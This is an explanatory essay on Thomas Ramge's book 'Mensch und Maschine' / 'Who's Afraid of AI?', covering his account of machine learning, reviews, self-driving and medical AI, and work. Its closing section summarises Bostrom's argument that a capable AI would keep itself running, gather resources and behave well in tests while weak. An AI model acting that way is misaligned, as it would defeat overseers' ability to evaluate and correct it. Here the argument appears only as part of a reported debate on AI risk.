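# Thomas Ramge's "Who's Afraid of AI?" (Mensch und Maschine): its arguments and reception

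## The book, its explanation of machine learning, and its reviews

*Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") is a short introduction to artificial intelligence by the German writer Thomas Ramge. Reclam published it in March 2018, and an English version, *Who's Afraid of AI?*, followed in 2019. Ramge writes for readers without technical training. He explains how computers came to make decisions that only people used to make, and he expects computers to make many of those decisions better than people do. He thinks machines are unlikely to seize power in the foreseeable future and worries instead about how companies and governments will use them.

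Ramge came to the subject as a journalist. In early 2018 he was technology correspondent of the business magazine *brand eins*, wrote for *The Economist*, and had published twelve non-fiction books and a novel, according to the author's note in APuZ (2018), a German political journal that printed an excerpt shortly before the book's publication. The Experiment, which publishes *Who's Afraid of AI?*, now credits him with more than twenty non-fiction books. He also holds a doctorate in the sociology of technology. He said in 2023 on *KI und Roboter*, a podcast of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), that his doctorate dealt with the automation of decisions by AI systems. The book also focuses on decisions more than on intelligence as such.

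### Editions and plan

Ramge's *Who's Afraid of AI?* appeared on 16 April 2019 and has 128 pages. The German National Library lists *Mensch und Maschine* (2024) as the tenth edition, "fully checked and supplemented", with 108 pages.

The most detailed public account of the 2024 text is a Polish review by Zweiffel (2025), in *Współdziałanie człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji* ("Cooperation between humans and artificial intelligence"), which goes through the book with page references. According to the review, the book mentions ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, twice. The introduction gives it as an example of a system that converses, and the history chapter presents it as the culmination of a long run of AI successes. A good deal of material from 2018 remains, including the growth forecast for the American economy up to 2035, the 700 million Chinese internet users, and the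 IBM program that analyses a patient's genome in ten minutes. This suggests that Ramge updated the examples and left the explanation much as it was.

After an introduction, the original edition, *Mensch und Maschine* (Ramge, 2018), discusses machines that make decisions and then gives what Ramge calls a "(very) short" history of AI. The third chapter explains neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths a training procedure adjusts. The next two chapters cover applications, the first AI as assistant, salesperson, lawyer and doctor, and the second robots. The sixth and last chapter discusses superintelligence and whether machines will seize power. Ramge asks what AI is, what it can do now and in the foreseeable future, and which abilities people will have to develop as machines catch up with them. He places himself between enthusiasts such as the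 inventor Ray Kurzweil and pessimists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks their extreme positions are good for business because they attract attention, but also useful because they get people interested.

### The Kitty Hawk moment

The introduction opens with a 2004 race in which the US Department of Defense offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cover 241 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. About a hundred teams entered, and the best vehicle got stuck in the first tenth of the course. Eight years later Google announced that its robot cars had driven hundreds of thousands of kilometres in ordinary traffic without an accident. Ramge compares this turnaround with the first powered flight, which the Wright brothers made at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1903. Would-be aviators had crashed for decades before that flight, and twenty years after it there was an aviation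 industry.

Ramge also cites a list of feats as evidence. Programs recognised faces more reliably than most people, diagnosed certain cancer cells more accurately than the best doctors, won at the board game Go and, in January 2017, out-bluffed the world's best poker players. A Japanese insurer had IBM's Watson system check claims. But he reminds the reader of the "AI winters", when big promises had ended in disappointment and even believers began to doubt, and he warns that start-ups in need of capital label software as AI when it learns nothing. He also observes that people call a machine intelligent while its ability is new and find it banal once it is a cheap product, as happened with the pocket calculator and the chess computer.

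The comparison still works well as a slogan. Boehlke (2026), a librarian in Hamburg, opens a review of two other AI books with it and adds that AI reached society at large with ChatGPT at the latest. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because it predicts the speed of change but not its direction. Ramge's lead example in 2018 was the self-driving car, but the product that brought AI to the general public four years later was ChatGPT, a program that writes text.

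### A Tesla, a lorry and a decision

Ramge uses the example of a Tesla on autopilot to show what it means for a machine to decide. The car is doing 130 kilometres an hour in the left lane of a motorway. A column of lorries is doing 90 in the right lane, and the last one indicates left. The car can hold its speed, accelerate to get past before the lorry moves, sound its horn if that is legal there, or brake and let the lorry out. Braking is safe only if no vehicle is following two metres behind.

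Ramge divides what happens next into recognition, insight and action. In recognition, sensors supply the car's position, the lorry's speed and the state of the road, and image-recognition software establishes that the blinking light belongs to the lorry and is not a roadworks lamp. (Ramge lists laser sensors among the equipment; Tesla's production cars have none, so the example describes automated cars in general.) In what Ramge calls insight, a computer in the car combines the fresh data with programmed rules and data from earlier driving. One rule is that the Tesla has right of way, but the earlier data show that lorry drivers sometimes pull out anyway. The software estimates how likely each course of action is to avoid a crash and still make progress, and picks the best. In the action step, a driver-assistance system beeps and leaves the choice to the human, while an autopilot brakes,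 hoots or drives on. A program that trades shares goes through the same steps but ends by pressing a buy button.

This is a very good explanation, whatever the safety record of the actual cars. It shows that the output is a choice under uncertainty, and that one machine can use both written rules and learned experience, which may conflict. It also makes clear how much depends on the first step, recognising what is on the road. In the same issue of APuZ that carried Ramge's excerpt, the Berlin computer scientist Raúl Rojas described a Tesla accident in which a white lorry stood across the motorway. The camera system could not tell the lorry from the clouds, an error that no later calculation could correct, and the car did not brake.

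Ramge then adds feedback to his explanation. If the Tesla crashes, it sends the data to a central computer, and after the next software update all Teslas will "hopefully" drive more defensively in such situations. Lending software that has approved too many bad loans tightens its criteria, and a harvesting machine that has picked unripe apples adjusts the mix of red and green at which it picks. Ramge considers this built-in self-correction the essential difference between AI and older computing. Calling it self-correction is an overstatement, because in most products engineers collect the data, train a new version, test it and release it, and the program keeps making the same mistake between updates.

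### From rules to examples

Ramge explains that from the 1940s on, programmers worked out a theory of a task, broke it down into rules and gave the rules to the machine. The machine was faster and more reliable than its programmer but had no knowledge the programmer lacked. This approach works for payrolls but fails wherever people have a skill and no theory of it. We can recognise a neighbour, or George Clooney, in bad light with half the face hidden, but we cannot say how. Hardly anyone could write exact instructions for teaching a child to swim. Ramge also cites the American judge Potter Stewart, who could not define pornography but said that he knew it when he saw it. People know how to do many things that they cannot put into rules, which is called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. For decades, it limited what programmers could automate.

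Machine learning gets around the limit by building software that improves from examples and feedback rather than following only rules written by a programmer. People set a goal and supply examples, and a training procedure finds a way to reach it. In Zweiffel's summary of the 2024 edition, the example is a program that learns to recognise horses. The program receives many pictures labelled as horses and forms a pattern from them, a sort of list of features. Each correct recognition strengthens certain nodes in the network, which makes the next picture easier to recognise.

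A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose the network turns the brightness values of a picture into a single number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that there is a horse in it. Every unit on the way multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on through a simple function. At the start the weights are random and *p* is worthless. Now comes a picture with the label "horse", and the network returns 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the helpful direction:

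new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The network then gets the next picture, with or without a horse, and the process repeats many thousands of times. It learns mostly from its mistakes, because a picture it already classifies correctly and with confidence hardly changes the weights. Nobody ever types in "mane" or "four legs". Whatever represents these features in the finished network is spread over a great many weights.

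Ramge's claim that AI dissolves Polanyi's paradox is half right. A machine can acquire a skill that people can't fully explain, but it can't explain the skill either. Rojas writes in APuZ that after millions of cat pictures the computer can tell what a cat is, but can't explain why if he asks. The 2024 edition takes up this problem. Zweiffel reports a simulated lending decision in which the network's choices resembled human reliance on stereotypes, and a call for "explainable AI", meaning systems that also show how they reached a result.

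The horse program is an example of supervised learning because every picture comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in unlabelled data. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, for the view that the future of the field lies in unsupervised learning, and gives as an example AlphaGo, the Go program that trained by playing against itself millions of times. AlphaGo is a poor example because it learned from who had won, and specialists call learning from that kind of reward reinforcement learning. LeCun's guess was a good one, though, and language models later bore it out.

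### Weak and strong AI

Ramge acknowledges that the term "artificial intelligence" has been disputed since a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College popularized it. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, preferred to read the German abbreviation KI as *künftige Informatik*, "future computing". Ramge adopts the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI is a computer doing a task that people until recently thought required human thought, such as handling an insurance claim or writing up a football match. The machine need not work the way a person would or copy the chemistry of the brain. Strong AI, the kind shown in films, has general intelligence and perhaps consciousness and interests of its own. In 2018 Ramge called it science fiction for now, and Zweiffel finds much the same verdict in 2024.

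This division is sensible for a short book because it lets Ramge discuss insurance claims without first settling what a mind is. But it combines the question of how wide a range of tasks a machine can manage with the question of whether the machine has a mind. Searle's own distinction concerned the second question, whether a computer with the right program would really have a mind or would only be a useful tool for studying one. Combining the two questions did no harm as long as every working system did a single job.

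### Reviews

The book received few reviews, and most were favourable. Sutherland, reviewing *Who's Afraid of AI?* in the American trade magazine *Foreword Reviews*, calls the English edition "a wonderful primer" and praises its length. The three-paragraph review mostly summarises the book. Sutherland accepts Ramge's view that nobody is close to building anything like a human brain, and identifies the feedback effect, Ramge's term for products that improve with use, as a threat to competition. *Foreword* states that it recommends only books its staff love, so a favourable verdict was very likely. The publisher now prints the verdict on the book's page.

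Zweiffel, who teaches media studies at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, published a seven-page review of the 2024 edition in the journal *Politeja* in 2025. He finds that Ramge shows convincingly how AI serves as an assistant to people, avoids setting humans and machines against each other, and exposes the weak points in forecasts of mass unemployment. He also agrees that any danger stems from human laziness or recklessness, because AI has no intentions of its own. He offers almost no criticism and does not assess the technical chapters in light of ChatGPT, which was more than two years old by then. He also mistakenly writes that customers of the clothing service Stitch Fix pay for the items they send back. In Ramge's own text, as APuZ printed it, customers keep what they like and the returns cost the company money.

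Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic. Nineteen people on Goodreads gave Ramge's *Who's Afraid of AI?* an average of about 3.4 stars out of five, and only one wrote a review. Reviewers paid more attention to *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, which Ramge wrote with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. *The New York Times* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* both covered it. Still, the little Reclam volume, *Mensch und Maschine*, reached a tenth edition within six years, which suggests that it found buyers without much help from critics.

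### The explanation after ChatGPT

None of these reviewers asked whether the explanation fits the systems that most people now mean by AI. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The central claim of Ramge's first chapter fits these models well. No linguist has managed to write down all the rules of a language, which is a clear example of Polanyi's paradox, but language models have learned to produce fluent prose from examples rather than from such rules.

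Another of Ramge's claims, that AI systems are narrow specialists, has fared badly. In *The Coming Age of AI*, The Experiment's 2019 interview for the English edition, he said that AI systems simulate human thinking "in fairly narrow contexts". Well-made ones were useful experts in their specialties, "but they remain idiot savants". His 2018 German text in APuZ calls them *nützliche Fachidioten*, roughly "useful specialist idiots". This was a fair description at the time. The horse network could only answer "horse" or "no horse", and anyone who wanted it to find tumours had to collect tumour pictures and retrain it. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition still presents AI systems as highly specialised, with AlphaGo unable to recognise a horse.

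Language models broke with this pattern. Their developers take text from books, websites and computer code and cut it into words or pieces of words. The network receives the beginning of a passage, say "The lorry indicated and pulled out into the left", and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The text contains the answer, "lane". If the network gives "lane" a probability of 0.6, the error is −ln 0.6, about 0.5, and the training program adjusts the weights just as it did in the horse example. Nobody has to label anything, so the supply of examples is enormous. This is close to what LeCun had hoped for, though specialists usually call it self-supervised learning.

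The result is general because the text is varied. To predict the word after "The capital of Portugal is", a network needs a fact. After "The German word for bread is", it needs some German, and after "17 + 26 =", some arithmetic. When the inspector in a detective story is about to name the murderer, it helps to have kept track of the clues. Most passages are new to the network in their exact wording, so memorization alone reduces its error only so far. The error falls further if the weights capture regularities that hold across many texts. The same weights have to handle recipes, contracts and program code, so a single network ends up with all of these abilities to some degree.

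The user then picks the language model's task by describing it in the same text input as the material to work on, whereas the horse network's task was fixed in its design. Someone who types three English sentences with their French translations, and then a fourth English sentence, has set a translation task, because the most likely continuation is the fourth sentence in French. The model's weights do not change.

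A network at this stage still works poorly as an assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, as in a questionnaire. So the developers train it again, first on examples of good answers and then with rewards. In the reward stage, people or other programs compare its answers, automatic checks test its mathematics and code, and the training program makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. Developers can also turn pictures into sequences of numbers and feed them to the same network. A current model can recognise the horse, translate a contract for its sale and write accounting software for the stable.

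Ramge was slow to see a break with earlier AI. On bpb's podcast in 2023, he granted that AI was getting a considerable push but called it nothing fundamentally new, and said that machines would not be able to write the really good things in the foreseeable future. He was right that the idea has a long history, and what counts as really good writing is a matter of taste. But the 2024 edition, as Zweiffel describes it, puts ChatGPT at the end of a line that runs from Watson's quiz victory through AlphaGo to the poker program Libratus. Each of those earlier systems was a champion at one game, while ChatGPT is a different kind of system that does not fit well into the distinction between weak and strong AI. It is far too versatile to be the specialist that Ramge calls weak AI, but it has not been shown to have the consciousness he associated with strong AI.

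## Better decisions and the future of work

Ramge's hopes for AI depend on sound data and a sound framework for each decision. He said in 2018, and repeated almost word for word in the 2019 interview, that under these conditions AI systems decide better, faster and more cheaply than lorry drivers, clerks, salespeople, doctors, investment bankers or personnel managers. Once machines can do this in a field, he expects nothing to stop their advance there, because investors everywhere follow returns in the long run. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition gives the hourly cost in Germany as 60 to 70 euros for a skilled worker and 3 to 6 euros for a robot.

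In an excerpt from the English edition, *Who's Afraid of AI?*, Ramge calls the automation of decisions an ethical challenge but also "a moral imperative". He argues that if self-driving cars can halve traffic deaths within ten years, we have to use them, and that if pattern recognition can save cancer patients, a doctors' lobby worried about its income must not slow it down. He also argues that if software teaches mathematics to poor children in South America, we can't complain that human teachers would be nicer.

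The argument is strong because it compares the machine with the people who would otherwise decide, who are often tired, drunk or looking at their phones. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year. A self-driving fleet that halved them would still kill 600,000 people, and each of those deaths could make headlines, but banning the fleet would lead to 600,000 more. Kalra and Groves (2017) calculated in *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives under most assumptions than waiting until they were almost flawless. In the teaching example the standard to beat is even lower, because the alternative may be no teacher at all.

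All of this depends on whether the "if" condition holds. Ramge's examples are a good test because he chose them as cases where machines had already outperformed people or soon would.

### Driving

In the 2018 introduction, Ramge describes automated driving as a problem that seemed insoluble but is now solved in principle, and he sees a clear path to a fully automatic car for the masses. His evidence includes the millions of miles that Tesla owners had driven on autopilot. A few pages later, he writes more cautiously that automated driving is far from perfect, and that machines drive better than people in good weather on clearly marked motorways. He thinks it is a matter of time before they can handle cities, night and fog.

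Tesla's Autopilot was the wrong evidence because it is driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains how driver assistance differs from self-driving in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stands ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervision. Miles driven at Level 2 can't show how well the system would drive alone, because the human prevents an unknown number of crashes. Supervising also adds risks, because the monotony makes attention fade and many drivers trust the system too much.

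Both dangers appear in Tesla's record. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. In the crashes with enough data to examine closely, an attentive driver could often have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. Ramge was too trusting when he wrote in 2018 that the autopilot alerts its driver in good time when a situation gets tricky.

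Driverless taxis have done much better. Waymo grew out of the Google project whose 2012 announcement Ramge quotes, and it opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million miles for Waymo's cars in driverless operation. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, it did 4% worse than human drivers.

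*Rise of the machines* reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The second figure suggests that the cars do not avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them instead.

Waymo's own, newer figures are even better. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. That is about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and publishes the list of crashes so that others can check it. But the benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped.

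Ramge's condition was about deaths, for which there is less evidence. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, one would expect three or four deaths over Waymo's whole mileage, or half as many if its cars were twice as safe. These numbers are too small to establish that the death rate has halved. The case that Waymo saves lives rests on the much larger drop in serious injuries, which is good but indirect evidence.

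Freeways have turned out to be a weak spot for Waymo's robotaxis, contrary to what Ramge expected in 2018. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several cars drove past signs closing a ramp, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. That November, California's motor vehicle department barred the company from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important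 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault.

Ramge had hoped that after a crash the next software update would make every car in the fleet more careful. Waymo's experience with school buses shows how uncertain that improvement is. Its cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin, and by 17 November 2025 the company had sent corrected software to the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update.

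None of this cancels the lower injury rate, and a self-driving car that misreads a police officer's hand signal can still be safer overall than a drunk human driver who reads it correctly. On surface streets in the cities it serves, Waymo comes close to meeting Ramge's condition. Nobody can say the same of its competitors, because only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies would have to be required to publish these figures before anyone could be given a duty to use safer machines.

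### Medicine

In the 2018 text, Ramge describes how the New York Genome Center uses IBM's Watson to analyse a patient's genome and propose a therapy in ten minutes, while highly qualified doctors need 160 hours. He writes that the return on such an investment is measured in human lives rather than dollars.

The figures come from *Comparing sequencing assays and human-machine analyses in actionable genomics for glioblastoma* (Wrzeszczynski et al., 2017), a paper with several co-authors from IBM. The study compared how Watson and a group of human experts analysed genetic data from one patient, a 76-year-old man with an aggressive brain tumour. Watson was far quicker, but the experts considered two of the mutations together and recommended a trial of a drug combination aimed at both, which Watson did not suggest. By then the man was too ill to enter any trial, and he died within a year of his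 diagnosis. The study therefore supports a claim about Watson's speed, but hardly any about the quality of its analysis.

Watson's later history also weakens the example. In 2018 the medical news site *STAT* reported on internal IBM documents about a sister product, Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, it had made "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations because it was trained on a small number of invented patients, so Ramge's condition about sound data was not met. In 2022 IBM sold most of the data and software of its Watson health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

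Much better evidence now exists for his general claim. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. An earlier Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), describes the set-up of a first version. The doctor or system starts with a few lines about a patient and must request every further finding from a language model that has the full case file. MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of physicians. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others watch the cost and check for mistakes.

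On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. The physicians had scored only 20% in the 2025 version, but Microsoft had forbidden them to look anything up, which critics rightly called unfair. This time they had reference materials. The journal prints such cases because they baffled people, and a generalist would normally send these patients to a specialist, so the second comparison, on typical emergency cases, is more telling. The system scored 80% on those and the physicians 47%. However, nobody in a simulation has to examine a frightened patient or live with the result of a treatment.

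Cancer screening, also one of Ramge's examples, offers better evidence from real patients. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that in Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists working in the usual way and had 44% fewer scans to read. Ramge describes a similar collaboration between doctor and software in The Experiment's interview. His dermatologist showed a dark mole to an AI system, which classified it as harmless, and the doctor agreed. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition also treats medical AI as an adviser that should show the evidence behind its proposal. The Microsoft study suggests that this view underestimated what AI can do in diagnosis.

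### Law

The 2024 edition also praises DoNotPay, an American chatbot that began by helping drivers contest parking tickets and later offered help with many other legal problems. According to Zweiffel, Ramge thinks that its simplicity, many uses and impartiality make expert knowledge more democratic. Like the children without a mathematics teacher, people who can't afford a lawyer could gain even from a mediocre service.

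DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the company with deceiving its customers. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents. The settlement, which the FTC made final in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service with a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

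The example is weak because Ramge treated a company's description of its product as evidence of what it could do. He had done the same with Watson, although his introduction warns about firms that label everything they sell as AI. The FTC did not show that a machine can't give good legal advice, and today's language models are far more capable than the product it examined. But someone with a parking ticket, unlike the regulator, has little chance of noticing bad advice.

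### Work

If machines decide better and more cheaply, people who decide for a living have reason to worry. In 2018 Ramge refused to predict how that would turn out. He starts with the Luddites, who smashed the first mechanical looms in central England in the early nineteenth century. Output grew quickly, but the Luddites' conditions got worse, and decades passed before their children and grandchildren saw higher wages. The historian Robert Allen calls the stagnation of wages between 1790 and 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the time. In the long run the machines created new occupations, from engineers to large numbers of bookkeepers, but the Luddites' generation did not benefit.

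Optimists hope for the same gains without the pause, while pessimists expect mass unemployment. In the chapter's most careful passage, which remains convincing, Ramge argues that both rely on too many uncertain assumptions and that the outcome depends mainly on how fast AI spreads through workplaces. The faster it spreads, the less time people have to retrain and governments have to adapt their social insurance.

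For the pessimistic view, Ramge cites *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They asked experts to judge whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, trained a statistical model on the answers, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Ramge mentions that colleagues attacked the method. The best-known objection came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), who pointed out that people with the same job title do different tasks. When they assessed the tasks of individual workers, the share at high risk fell to 9%.

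By 2023 Ramge had become more confident. On bpb's podcast he said that he was not worried about a lack of work, and that it was good the Oxford forecast had not come true. The second remark was unfair to Frey and Osborne, who had estimated what machines could technically take over and had allowed up to twenty years for it.

On the podcast, Ramge mainly argues that the total amount of work would shrink only if machines automated much of life and people also lost their creativity or their appetite for new things. He doubts that people will. He expects them to use the time they gain to invent things that only people can make, and he thinks care for the old and the sick will count for more because simulated empathy is not real empathy. He adds that robots are improving slowly and that Germany is short of craftsmen, carers and good teachers, so he sees slow automation as the pressing problem.

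The argument's weak point is its assumption that new tasks will go to people. Power looms created bookkeeping work that they could not do themselves, whereas a language model can often take on a new office task as soon as someone describes it. Jobs in care and crafts are safer for now, but a fifty-year-old insurance clerk may be unwilling or unable to become a nurse.

Ramge expected office workers to suffer, saying in the 2019 interview that AI would "especially affect white-collar knowledge workers", who would go through what factory workers already had. Call centres are an early test of this prediction. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the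 Philippines, however, the industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers at contact-centre and business-process firms in 2025, as *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026.

Programmers are a harder case, because AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, in a study MIT Sloan presented in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it, so a large gain at one step of a job can lead to only a small gain in what reaches customers.

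This may help to explain why the growth that Ramge's optimists promised has not yet arrived. He cites a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could raise American growth to 4.6% a year by 2035, almost twice the rate without it, and more than triple German growth to 2.7%. The German figure appears to be a mistake. *Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth*, Accenture's 2016 study, has growth more than tripling to 2.7% in Japan and roughly doubling to 3% in Germany. The American economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025. Germany's grew by 0.2% in 2025, after shrinking for two years. Neither economy has so far moved towards Accenture's forecast, though 2035 is still nine years away.

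Mass unemployment has not arrived either, so Ramge's optimism on that point has held so far. But in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. That those workers still have work fits what Ramge said on the podcast, but most of them are earning less while the technology improves, which was the Luddites' complaint in his 2018 chapter.

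## Whether machines could escape human control

The last chapter of Ramge's book moves from job losses to whether machines might take power. In the 2018 edition of *Mensch und Maschine*, Ramge answers in advance that AI systems will not subjugate humanity *vorerst* ("for the time being"). He is replying mainly to Kurzweil and Bostrom, whom he labels "euphoric" and "apocalyptic", though their books contain more argument than those labels suggest.

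### What Kurzweil and Bostrom expect

Kurzweil bases his hope on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology helps engineers build the next, so he expects progress to grow exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate at which the century began. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known predictions, that AI will match people in every ability by 2029 and that people will merge with their machines by 2045, becoming a billion times more intelligent. He calls this merger the Singularity, and imagines tiny robots in the bloodstream connecting the brain to outside computers. People would then have little reason to fear the machines, which would be part of them. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past forecasts 86% accurate, but some independent estimates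 are much lower.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom writes at the start that his book is not about exponential growth or the singularity, and he puts little weight on historical trends. He is interested in what happens once a machine can improve itself, and writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

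Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. As long as people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence *I* then grows exponentially. If the work also gets easier as the system gets smarter, so that *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*², the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where Kurzweil's word comes from. But if recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion.

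Bostrom also argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, however silly. Most aims would give it a reason to keep running and to gather resources. Skeptic magazine retells his best-known example, in which a paperclip-making machine runs out of raw material and starts using any atoms nearby, including those in people. A clever system would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes him as saying that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The AI researcher Goertzel (2015) reads him as wanting heavy regulation, perhaps even a rule allowing only government-approved researchers to develop advanced AI.

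Kurzweil and Bostrom are closer than Ramge's contrast implies. Bostrom became a transhumanist as a young man, according to The New Yorker. In his 2018 text, Ramge describes that movement, which hopes to merge people with machines, as a wild mixture of techno-utopians with an often esoteric streak. Both Kurzweil and Bostrom expect machines to surpass people. Kurzweil assumes people will share in the machines' power, while Bostrom thinks someone must first work out how to keep such machines serving human purposes.

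### "In the foreseeable future"

In a 2019 interview with The Experiment, Ramge said that AI systems "will not enslave humanity in the foreseeable future". He would not guess what computing would be like in two centuries, but said that computer scientists knew of no technical path to a superhuman dictator. He thought human stupidity was much more likely than AI to wipe us out, through nuclear war, experiments with dangerous viruses or reluctance to deal with climate change.

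Nobody knows a path, but this is weak evidence about timing, because inventors often find the path shortly before they succeed. In the epigraph to Ramge's introduction, Wilbur Wright recalls telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Ramge said on bpb's podcast in 2023 that nobody can predict real technological breakthroughs, and this must apply to unwelcome ones too.

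The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. By this he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg in November. Both men work for a company that sells AI, though 2028 was already Legg's central estimate by 2011. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more reserved in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they do not assume that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. Ramge could agree with that. But they still take the automation of AI research seriously, and Bostrom's ratio becomes relevant at that point.

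Ramge put no numbers on his comparison of AI with human stupidity. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and nuclear war 0.07%. Specialists in each field gave 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. The forecasters did rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. These are guesses, but the extinction estimates do not support Ramge's ranking of what might "wipe us off the planet".

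### Chips and brains

According to Zweiffel, Ramge accepts in the 2024 edition that computing power has grown exponentially but argues that physical limits will end this growth. Citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, he says that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, must fail once circuit paths are so thin that signals blur. He is right that there is a limit, because at a scale of a few nanometres electrons leak through barriers that should hold them back.

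However, AI never depended on shrinking circuits alone. Doubling every two years is growth of about 1.4 times a year, but Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies achieved this largely by buying more chips, running them longer and choosing designs that suit neural networks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had also halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

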